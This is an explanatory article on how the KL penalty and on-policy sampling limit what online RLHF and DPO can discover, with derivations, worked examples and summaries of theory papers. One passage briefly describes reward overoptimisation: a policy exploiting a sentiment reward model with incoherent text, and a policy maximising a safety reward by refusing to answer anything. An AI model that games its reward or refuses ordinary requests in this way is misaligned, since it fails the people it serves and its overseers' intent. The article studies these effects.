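# Exploration under KL regularisation in online RLHF: how the reference model limits what training can discover

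## How online preference learning works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people, or another model standing in for them, compare a language model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Most versions also keep the model close to a fixed starting point, the reference model, which is usually the same language model after supervised fine-tuning (earlier training on good sample answers). In online RLHF, the model being trained generates the responses that are compared.

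Suppose a user asks for a proof of a theorem in geometry. The reference model nearly always answers with a page of correct but laborious algebra. Once in a million attempts, it writes a three-line argument that any reader would prefer. If training draws 20,000 responses to this prompt from the reference model, the chance that the short proof appears at least once is about 2%. If it never appears, judges can't compare it with other responses, so training can't learn that they would prefer it. Training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so making the short proof common incurs this penalty even after someone has found it. The question is how far these two effects limit what online training can discover.

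### The training loop

A language model gives a probability to every response y it could write to a prompt x. This makes it a policy, written π, and the reference model is the policy π_ref. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of online preference learning to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles.

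Each round begins with a prompt from a fixed collection. The current policy, which in the first round is the reference model, samples two responses, and a judge picks the better one. The theory mostly assumes two responses, but Ziegler and colleagues showed their labellers four at a time to get more out of each reading of the prompt. They asked for choices because people in early trials could not give consistent numerical scores. Choices are also noisy. On four-way comparisons for two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%.

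The judgements then train a reward model, a network that assigns a single number r(x, y) to a prompt and a response. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise from rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(gap), which is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

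Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adding the same amount to all of those rewards changes no prediction, so they have no natural zero, and away from the labelled responses they are extrapolated. Each reward is a single number that also reflects whatever else influenced the raters, including fatigue, vague instructions and disagreement about values.

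A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy. It samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards those that score well after the penalty. The next round starts from the updated policy, whose responses go to the judge. In their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit, each time on labelled data that included responses from the changing policy.

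### The objective and its penalty

The policy update maximises

J(π) = E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward, taken over prompts and over the responses that π itself produces. The second is the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price: Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a larger β as keeping the model closer to its starting point and a smaller one as leaving more freedom to pursue reward. For one prompt the divergence is

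KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

with the sum running over all responses. A toy case makes the size of it clearer. Let a prompt have only two possible responses. The reference model gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time; A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1.

| Probability of B after training | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty, β = 0.1 | Reward minus penalty, β = 0.5 |
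|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.34 | −0.31 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 0.54 | −1.30 |

With the weak penalty, the best policy usually answers B. With β = 0.5, a policy that gives B half the time is already worse than no training, and the best probability for B is only about 7%. Raising B from 1% to 100% gives a KL divergence of 4.61, but dropping B altogether gives only 0.01, so the penalty does very little to stop a policy from losing a rare response.

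Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for using the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also preserves variety in the output. In their style tasks, the judges rated style alone, so only the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The researchers observe that maximising a positive-sentiment score without it would lead to incoherent continuations. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds that a policy that maximises a safety reward tends to avoid answering anything. Exploiting a reward model's errors in this way is called reward overoptimisation, and according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty against it.

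Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL coefficient β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences from the reference model. For some experiments, they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

### Direct preference optimisation

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is cumbersome. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. The policy that maximises J(π), called the regularised optimum, gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). They read this relation backwards. If a policy is the optimum for some reward, then that reward must equal β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra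 term cancels. For a pair in which the judge preferred y_w to y_l, the loss becomes

−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the reward-model loss from above, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the rewards. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. Because the ratios are relative to π_ref, the loss measures how much the policy has improved on the reference model's odds, even when the reference model already favoured the better response.

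DPO removes the separate reward model, and its loss can be computed on responses from any source. The loss only has terms for responses in the dataset, so the probability of any other response changes only as a side effect. Lambert describes one such effect, in which training often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the rejected one more than the chosen one, and the freed probability may go to text that no judge has evaluated.

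### Offline, iterative and online training

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues first described it, is an offline method that samples pairs of responses from the reference model, collects labels for them, and trains on that fixed dataset. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the online alternative as a sequence of rounds. In each round, the current policy writes two responses, the judge labels them, and the next policy is trained on all the pairs collected so far. Fully online DPO adds one pair per round, while iterative DPO draws a large batch from each policy and updates the policy fewer times.

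Offline and online training differ by degree. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this difference by the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an answer checker as judge for mathematics and a reward model for general instructions. On the Math500 benchmark, offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, while every method that refreshed the generating model, whether at each step or only every hundred steps, reached between 57% and 59%. The gap was larger on general instructions, where offline DPO won 53% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark and the versions that refreshed at least every ten steps won 79% to 83%. It seems to matter that the responses are roughly current, but refreshing at every step added little. The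 settings varied in whether the reference model stayed fixed or moved along with the generator, so these figures do not isolate the effect of fresh responses under one fixed penalty.

Fresh responses help because a reward model trained on the reference model's responses may inaccurately score a policy that has learned to write differently. The benefit depends on the task and on the judge. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labellers preferred the online version's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time but saw no difference on the style tasks. *CroCo* (2026) reports that online DPO did worse than offline DPO when an outside reward model scored the responses, because training kept amplifying that model's biases. Fresh responses also aren't necessarily new in kind, since a policy that writes algebra can keep writing algebra in every round.

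### A prompt as a bandit problem

The standard example of this difficulty is the two-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces two slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose machine A pays one coin on 50% of pulls and machine B on 80%. The gambler tries each once and from then on always pulls the one with the higher average payout so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, A pays on the first try and B does not. B's average is then zero and A's always stays above zero, so the gambler never tries B again. Always choosing the option that looks best is called exploiting, while trying B again at the risk of losing a coin is called exploring. A good strategy explores enough to correct early bad luck without wasting too many pulls on bad machines.

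Theorists treat single-turn RLHF as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context and each possible response is an arm. The reward applies to the whole response, and the next prompt does not depend on what the model wrote. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) calls the problem a KL-regularised contextual bandit when the KL penalty is included. The learner tries two responses at a time and observes only which one the judge preferred.

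This bandit differs from the gambler's in two ways. First, it has too many arms to try each one. The continuations in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues were only 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), but GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10^112 of them. Learning therefore has to rely on the reward model to generalise from one response to similar ones. Second, the learner samples responses from its policy instead of picking arms directly, so a response with a probability of one in a million comes up about once in a million draws. Xie and colleagues use the term "passive exploration" for training that relies on this randomness alone to produce new responses; other theory papers call it "greedy sampling".

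### Three separate limits

Several different obstacles can keep the short geometry proof out of the trained model, and removing one of them need not remove the others.

The objective itself may keep the proof rare. Even if every reward were known exactly, training would stop at the regularised optimum. If β is large compared with the proof's advantage in reward, the optimal policy still almost never generates the proof.

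Sampling limits which responses training encounters on the way to the optimum. When β is small, the optimal policy may write the short proof nearly every time, but a training run of realistic length can still end without sampling it once.

Even when the judge sees both proofs, their comparisons give limited information about the size of the reward gap. If the short proof's reward is 5 points higher, under the Bradley–Terry model the long one wins about once in 150 comparisons; if it is 10 points higher, about once in 22,000. A few dozen comparisons are too few to distinguish these cases, although the regularised optimum depends on the size of the gap. Comparing the short proof with another response of similar quality would give more information about its reward, but the policy would have to produce that response too.

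## How far the penalty lets a model move from its reference

A response's probability at the regularised optimum depends on its reward, on β, and on its probability under the reference model.

### Deriving the regularised optimum

Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. The earlier objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

with natural logarithms. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's responses as it generates them, works through the maximisation with a Lagrange multiplier. The idea is that adding a sliver of probability to response y changes J at the rate

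r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would raise J. Call the common rate c and solve for π(y):

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) · exp( −(c + β)/β )

The last factor is the same for all responses, and it has to make the probabilities add up to 1. This gives the regularised optimum, written π*:

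π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

There is only one maximum, because J is strictly concave.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a generalised Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in the place of the likelihood. This is easiest to see in the odds between two responses a and b:

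π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

In the earlier toy case, B had odds of 1 to 99, a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.5. The update multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4, which raises its probability from 1% to the 7% given earlier. Only reward differences divided by β matter, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Solving the formula for r and substituting it into J gives a second useful identity:

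J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The best achievable value is therefore β log Z, and any other policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from the optimal policy. Regularised regret adds up this shortfall over the rounds of training. Practical algorithms often optimise approximations to J, so the formula describes the optimum of J, which a training run may not reach.

### The reach bound

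Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β). Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, so it lies in the same interval. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

No response can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was in the reference model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves this for R = 1. The lemma covers every reward function with values in the range, so if each round of training computes the regularised optimum for its latest reward estimate, the bound holds for every round's policy, however wrong the estimate. More rounds don't loosen the bound as long as β and the reference model stay fixed.

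The argument needs a limit on the rewards. Designers can clip or normalise a reward model's output, but Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO has no comparable built-in limit, so its implied reward can take any value. They prove that when the reference model leaves some responses uncovered, a policy can fit the implied rewards accurately on the reference model's own responses and still have J = −∞.

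If the reference model never gives a response y, so that π_ref(y) = 0, the formula gives π*(y) = 0 whatever the reward. Any policy that gives y positive probability has an infinite KL divergence, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. Even as β approaches zero, according to Zhao, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model supports, which may not include the best response overall. Language models rarely have exact zeros because their final layer gives every token some probability. However, many systems cut off the least likely tokens when they sample, so a response that needs one of those tokens will never appear, even though its probability in the formula is positive.

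### A response with one chance in a billion

Return to the geometry prompt, but make the short proof rarer. The reference model now writes it once in a billion attempts. It has a reward of 1, and every other response has a reward of 0. The regularised optimum gives the short proof the probability

10⁻⁹ · exp(1/β) / ( 10⁻⁹ · exp(1/β) + 1 − 10⁻⁹ )

| β | Largest possible increase, exp(1/β) | Probability of the short proof at the optimum | Gain in J over the reference model |
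|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.05 | 490 million times | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.0483 | 1 billion times | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion times | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The optimal policy changes abruptly as β falls. It almost never produces the short proof at β = 0.1, but produces little else at β = 0.04. The proof reaches even odds at β = 1/log(10⁹), or about 0.048, where exp(1/β) offsets its one-in-a-billion probability under the reference. In general, the switch comes near the reward advantage divided by log(1/π_ref(y)). Because rarity enters only through a logarithm, a proof a thousand times more likely, at one in a million, would raise the switch point only to 0.072. The reward advantage has a larger effect, and increasing it from 1 to 5 would raise the switch point for the one-in-a-billion proof to 0.24.

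For a real language model, "the response" should mean the set of all wordings of the same proof. A single text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, even if the model writes some version of it all the time. If all wordings earn the same reward, the formula applies to their combined probability.

The last column of the table matters for reading theorems because, at β = 0.1, a policy that never gives the short proof loses only two millionths on the regularised objective, even though it misses nearly all the available reward. Ji and colleagues point out more generally that an algorithm with very low regularised regret need not do well when regret counts reward alone.

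So far the rewards have been known in advance. Now suppose that training has to find the short proof by sampling the reference model. This takes a billion draws on average, regardless of β. A run that draws a million responses to this prompt has a 0.1% chance of sampling the proof, and a run would need about three billion draws for a 95% chance. At β = 0.04, the optimum gives the proof 99% of the time, but a realistic run will almost certainly never sample it. At β = 0.1, finding the proof would barely matter, because the optimum with the correct reward still gives it only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

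Sampling from the current policy instead doesn't help if the reward model scores the short proof like any other response. The updates then don't favour the proof, so its probability stays close to one in a billion. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie et al.) uses this idea to prove a failure theorem for online DPO.

### The price of regularisation

Setting the search problem aside again, how much reward does the penalty itself cost? Compare the optimum with a policy that always gives the best response, y_best. That policy earns r(y_best), and its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/π_ref(y_best)), so its value is

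r(y_best) − β · log( 1 / π_ref(y_best) )

The regularised optimum has at least this value. Its average reward is at least as large as its value, because the penalty it pays is never negative. Therefore

r(y_best) − (average reward of π*) ≤ β · log( 1 / π_ref(y_best) )

If several responses tie for best, the same argument works with their combined probability.

For the one-in-a-billion proof, the right-hand side is 20.7 times β. At β = 0.01, the penalty lowers the reward by at most 0.21. At β = 0.04, the bound is 0.83, but the actual loss is only 0.014. The bound is loose here because the last step of the argument drops the optimum's own penalty term, which is 0.81.

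At β = 0.05 the bound is 1.04, which is uninformative because rewards only run from 0 to 1. More generally, the optimum never earns less on average than the reference model, so the bound is uninformative once β · log(1/π_ref(y_best)) reaches the gap between the best reward and the reference model's average reward. In the example, this happens at almost exactly the β where the short proof stops dominating. The bound is also uninformative if the reference model gives the best response zero probability.

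A divergence of 20.7 would not be unusual in practice. When Song and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, DPO ended at a divergence of 44.9 from the reference model. Adding an explicit KL penalty, estimated on fresh responses from the policy, reduced this to 27.1 and raised the win rate from 42% to 46%. Either divergence would be enough to make a one-in-a-billion response routine. But many small changes of style can add up to the same divergence, so these figures are not evidence that training discovered anything rare.

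The bound also explains why theorists care about small β. Xie and colleagues note that a guarantee on the regularised objective becomes a guarantee on plain reward if β is small enough. In the example, the bound ensures a loss below 0.1 only if β is below 0.0048. At that value exp(1/β) is about 10⁹⁰, so a theorem that requires a number of samples proportional to exp(1/β) would be worthless, and theorists look for one without that factor.

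### Measuring what a reference model contains

Whether training can learn from a reference model's responses depends on how well they represent a better policy's responses. Suppose a reward model scores every response as 0. Its average squared error on the reference model's responses is one in a billion, so it looks perfect. On responses from the optimum at β = 0.04, the error is 0.99. If a policy makes no response more than C times as likely as the reference model does, the average squared error on the policy's responses is at most C times the error on the reference model's. Here the error grows by a factor of 986 million, which is exactly the ratio of the short proof's probability under the optimum to its probability under the reference model.

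Theorists define several such ratios, and they can differ enormously. A class of three policies, still with β = 0.04, allows a comparison: the reference model, the optimal policy for the true reward, and the optimal policy for a mistaken reward. The mistaken reward is 0 for everything except one nonsense string, which has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and receives a reward of 1.

**Worst-case density ratio.** Xie and colleagues write this as C_conc(Π), for a class of policies Π:

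C_conc(Π) = max π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over all π in Π, prompts x and responses y

In the example the ratio is 72 billion, because the mistaken optimum makes the nonsense string 72 billion times as likely as before. The ratio is therefore determined by a response that nobody wants. When the class includes every possible policy, Song and colleagues call a limit on this ratio global coverage. This condition is very demanding. There are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens, so at least one must have a reference probability below 10⁻¹¹², and the ratio exceeds 10¹¹² for a policy that always produces it.

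In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) use the **coverage coefficient**, which is the same maximum for a single policy, the regularised optimum. The reach bound keeps it below exp(R/β). They describe it informally as the number of responses one must draw from the reference model before a high reward turns up by chance, and they prove that it also limits how efficiently an algorithm can compute a good policy. In the example, the informal description is accurate at β = 0.04, where the coefficient is 986 million and finding the short proof takes about a billion draws. It fails at β = 0.1, where the coefficient is only 22,000 but finding the proof still takes a billion draws, because the coefficient measures how hard it is to imitate the optimum, and at that β the optimum itself hardly ever gives the proof. Researchers often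 use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, as an empirical stand-in for coverage.

**Coverability.** Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a ratio that doesn't involve the reference model at all. It compares every policy in the class with the best data distribution μ that anyone could design:

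min over μ of ( max π(y|x) / μ(y|x), over all π in Π, prompts x and responses y )

In the example, a dataset containing about half ordinary responses, half copies of the short proof and a trace of the nonsense string covers all three policies to within a factor of 2 (the exact coverability is 1.99). If the class instead had a separate policy for each of a thousand candidate proofs, coverability would be roughly a thousand, however rare the candidates were. Coverability measures how many substantially different things the learner might have to try. The learner can't collect the ideal dataset directly, because that would require already knowing the short proof. Even so, the 2022 paper proves that an algorithm that explores deliberately can learn efficiently when coverability is low, under a further assumption about the functions it uses to predict reward.

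**Coverage within a KL ball.** Song and colleagues also consider the largest density ratio among all policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε. A small ε does not keep this ratio small. A policy at a divergence of 0.1 can give the short proof 0.7% of the time, nearly seven million times as often as the reference model. Another can make the nonsense string 3.6 trillion times as likely. KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so a policy can make a very rare response far more likely as long as it still gives that response only occasionally. The reach bound is stronger in this respect, because it limits every response separately. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, therefore assume coverage within the ball separately, because the KL constraint does not guarantee it.

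Song and colleagues use this measure to show that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage for a performance guarantee, while reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs coverage only within a ball of radius 2R/β. Judges label no new responses during reinforcement learning in their setting, so the advantage comes from the reward model's limited range and from measuring the penalty on the policy's own samples. The weaker coverage requirement makes little difference in the one-in-a-billion example, because the radius at β = 0.04 is 50 and a policy that always gives the short proof is inside the ball, at a distance of only 20.7.

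**Feature coverage.** The four ratios so far treat every response as unrelated to the others. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a list of numerical features describes each response and that rewards are a weighted sum of these features. Feature coverage is the smallest C such that every weighted sum of the features has at most C times as much variance under the optimal policy as under the reference model. It never exceeds the density ratio and may be far smaller.

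In the example, feature coverage remains large for any choice of features. Since the weighted sum must reproduce the rewards, some combination of features equals 1 for the short proof and 0 for everything else, up to an added constant. The variance of this combination is one in a billion under the reference model and 0.0135 under the optimum, so feature coverage is at least 13.5 million.

| Measure | What it compares with what | Value in the example, β = 0.04 |
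|---|---|---|
| Worst-case density ratio | All three policies with the reference model | 72 billion |
| Coverage coefficient | The true optimum with the reference model | 986 million |
| Coverability | All three policies with the best possible data | 1.99 |
| Coverage within a KL ball, ε = 0.1 | All policies in the ball with the reference model | At least 3.6 trillion |
| Feature coverage | Feature variance under the true optimum with that under the reference model | At least 13.5 million |

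Both papers led by Xie use the symbol C_cov for coverability, while Foster and colleagues use it for the coverage coefficient. The argument in parentheses usually distinguishes the two quantities, since it is a class of policies in C_cov(Π) and a single policy in C_cov(π*). Confusing them here would cause an error by a factor of about 500 million.

### Responses that gain probability without being sampled

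One objection to the search argument is that language models generalise, so a response may become more likely without ever appearing in training if it shares features with responses that judges liked.

In a small simulation, Song and colleagues gave each of 100 artificial responses 16 numerical features, made the reward a weighted sum of the features, and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model raised its probability, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. A fall in the probability of both responses in a pair, which Lambert described as a side effect of DPO, can therefore be the right outcome when a better response exists outside the data.

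A variant of the geometry example shows how much this can help. Suppose half of the ordinary proofs use no symmetry and earn 0, the other half use a little and earn 0.2, and the short proof relies on symmetry entirely and earns 1. If reward is proportional to the use of symmetry, the pattern can be learned from comparisons between the two kinds of ordinary proof. Judges prefer the slightly symmetric kind only 55% of the time, so learning the pattern takes many comparisons, but about 10,000 are enough to estimate the short proof's reward with a standard error of 0.1. With the correct estimate and β = 0.04, the optimal policy produces the short proof 49% of the time, even though no judge has seen it. The short proof's density ratio is still 490 million, but feature coverage is only 16.

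Generalisation does not help in the original example, because all the ordinary responses earn the same reward and comparing them gives no information about the best response. It removes the need to sample the best response only when differences among the sampled responses indicate what the best one is like.

It also has to favour the right responses. A false proof that looks symmetric would gain probability just as the true one does, and comparisons among ordinary proofs would not show which is true. Song and colleagues ran a second simulation with 500 responses and no shared features, and compared only half of the responses. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen half, whose rewards could have been anything. Small errors in the estimated reward also matter when β is small. In the symmetry example, estimating the short proof's reward as 0.9 or 1.1 instead of 1 would change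 its probability at the optimum from 49% to 11% or 88%, respectively.

The reach bound still holds, because it makes no assumption about how the algorithm learned the rewards. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the symmetry example produces the short proof about five times in a million, however well the reward model generalises.

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments on two model families, trained in turn on mathematics and on following instructions, with a program checking the answers. Training mainly reranked ways of opening a response that were already available in the base model. When the researchers controlled the first few tokens, the choice of opening changed how readily the model found correct mathematical answers. This suggests that when rewarding one kind of response makes another more likely, much of the effect comes through familiar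 openings. Training could therefore raise the probability of a proof that is rare only because it starts in an unusual way, if other proofs that start the same way are rewarded. It would help less with a proof that depends on an unusual step in the middle. The experiments used checked answers rather than preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

Kim and colleagues show that the benefits of generalisation can also compound in online training. Each update can bring the policy closer to the optimum, where its responses are more informative and make the next update more accurate. But the first batch must be large enough to start this process, and the required size grows with feature coverage. The original one-in-a-billion proof would require millions of comparisons before the first useful update.

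## When sampling from the current model misses good responses

The case against passive exploration assumes that the best response is rare under the reference model and that comparing ordinary responses with one another reveals nothing about it. If both are true, training has to wait until the model happens to sample that response, as with the one-in-a-billion proof. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) starts from this argument, as does much of the work on exploration bonuses. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about how rare good responses are and how much ordinary comparisons reveal about them.

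### A second policy for exploring

Xiong and colleagues gave the first full theoretical analysis of iterated preference learning under a KL penalty. They assume that d known features describe each response, that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. In each batch, two policies each generate one response to every prompt. The main policy maximises the current reward estimate minus the KL penalty. The other policy, called the enhancer, is used only to make the comparisons informative. The guarantee covers only the main policy, so bad responses from the enhancer don't count against it.

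The choice of enhancer depends on the data available at the start. Many projects begin with a large fixed dataset. Llama 2's developers, for example, started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected another 1.4 million during training. If the fixed dataset has good coverage, the enhancer can simply be the reference model. Good coverage here means that the dataset contains enough comparisons to estimate the reward along one particular direction, the difference between the average features of the optimum's responses and those of the reference model's. When the offline and online datasets are about the same size, the part of the error bound due to coverage shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

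Fresh data help even in this favourable case because, as the main policy approaches the optimum, comparing its responses with those of the reference model directly measures the difference that matters.

Without good coverage, the enhancer has to explore explicitly. For each candidate policy, the algorithm calculates the remaining uncertainty about the difference in reward between the candidate's responses and the main policy's. A candidate qualifies if β times its KL divergence from the main policy is no larger than this uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues prove that the regularised optimum qualifies with high probability. The algorithm picks the qualifying policy with the greatest uncertainty. Judges then compare its responses with the main policy's, which reduces the uncertainty in that direction. With d features, the number of directions to test is limited.

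This scheme comes within ε of the optimal value of J after a number of comparisons proportional to d²/ε², apart from logarithmic terms and a factor for the size of the rewards. It takes a little more than d · log d rounds, or about 36 for ten features. The bound does not depend on the coverage of the reference model or on exp(1/β). The reward factor is (2 + e^B + e^(−B))², where B limits the size of the reward weights. It grows from about 26 at B = 1 to about 22,600 at B = 5, because comparisons with a nearly certain winner carry little information.

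The theorem concerns the number of comparisons and assumes that the necessary computation can be done. For a neural network, no formula gives the uncertainty, so practitioners use substitutes. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic paired models from different stages of training, and the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Xiong and colleagues use best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and a reward model picks one. This makes any given response at most n times as likely. With n = 8, the probability of the one-in-a-billion geometry proof would rise to at most eight in a billion. Best-of-n sampling therefore improves the choice among responses the policy already gives but hardly helps to find rare ones.

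### What fresh data added in experiments

Xiong and colleagues tested their approach on a 3-billion-parameter model with β = 0.1, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Offline DPO used 77,000 comparisons from a fixed dataset. The iterated version used 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds, with the initial model as the enhancer. A third method, multi-step rejection sampling, used no new judgements from the judge. Instead, it trained its own reward model on the fixed data, used it to label new responses, and moved towards the optimum in stages.

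| Method | Judge's reward, familiar prompts | Judge's reward, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterated DPO with new judgements | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The same reward model supplied the training labels and the final scores, which favours methods that query it more. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared the iterated model with offline DPO on 100 familiar prompts. The iterated model won 42 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 45. Its average response length also rose from 161 in the first round to 263 in the third, compared with 241 for offline DPO, so length may explain some of the gain.

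Multi-step rejection sampling achieved most of the improvement without any new judgements. Rejection sampling turns samples from the reference model into samples from the optimum by discarding most responses and keeping those with high reward. If the typical response falls short of the best by a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, a single stage keeps only about one response in 22,000. Lowering β gradually over 11 stages, each sampling from the previous stage's policy, raises the share kept at each stage to about 40%. This works when responses of intermediate quality lead from one stage to the next. It would not find the one-in-a-billion proof if all the other responses had equal rewards, because the first stage would still have to draw the proof from the reference model.

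A larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, with best-of-8 sampling as the enhancer. The model had overtaken offline DPO by the second round, and after the third it won 24% of comparisons with GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. Neither experiment used the enhancer that maximises uncertainty, so the results support training on fresh responses but don't test the explicit exploration in the theorem.

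### How online DPO can stay at the reference model

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail even though it collects fresh responses from the current model. For any β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087, they construct a reference model on which it can fail for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. With a probability that does not shrink as β falls, every policy it produces in those rounds has a value of J at least 1/8 below the maximum.

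The construction has one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward ½. The reference model gives the good response with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)). Online DPO chooses between only two policies, the reference model and the regularised optimum. The optimum gives the good response at least 99% of the time, so the KL penalty does not keep that response rare.

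In the first round, the policy is the reference model, and both of its samples are the ordinary response with probability (1 − p)². When that happens, the judge compares a response with itself. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then cancel, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69, for every policy the learner considers. The proof breaks this tie in favour of the reference model, so the second round starts where the first did. After 1/(2p) rounds, the probability that the good response has never appeared is about 37%.

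A policy that always gives the good response has an expected reward of 1 and a KL penalty of β · log(1/p), which is exactly 1/8, so its value is 7/8. The reference model has no penalty and an expected reward of ½ + p/2, which is at most ¾ because p is below ½. The gap between their values is therefore at least 1/8, and it approaches 3/8 as β falls.

| β | Probability of the good response under the reference model | Rounds for which online DPO can fail |
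|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

Here the policy is still the reference model and all the data come from it, so there is no mismatch between the current policy and its data, which is what on-policy sampling usually helps to correct. Xie and colleagues stress that this failure differs from the problem that makes offline DPO worse than online methods. Iterative DPO, with its larger batches, fails in the same way, and so would reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

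The tie-break matches how training behaves, because a pair of identical responses has a gradient of zero and a model that starts at the reference therefore stays there. Breaking the tie the other way would produce the good response in the next round, but this amounts to optimism, which Xie and colleagues' own algorithm, XPO, adds to DPO through an exploration bonus.

One weakness of the construction is that the ordinary responses are all identical. A real model would write many versions of the ordinary response, and differences among them might indicate that a better response exists.

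### How one batch can improve the next

Kim and colleagues accept that a learner needs enough samples to encounter good responses at all. They object that Xie and colleagues' argument gives no rate at which the error falls after that, so it can't explain why online DPO does so much better than offline DPO in practice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual informal explanation, that on-policy sampling keeps shifting the responses towards better ones. Kim and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which they call the coverage improvement principle.

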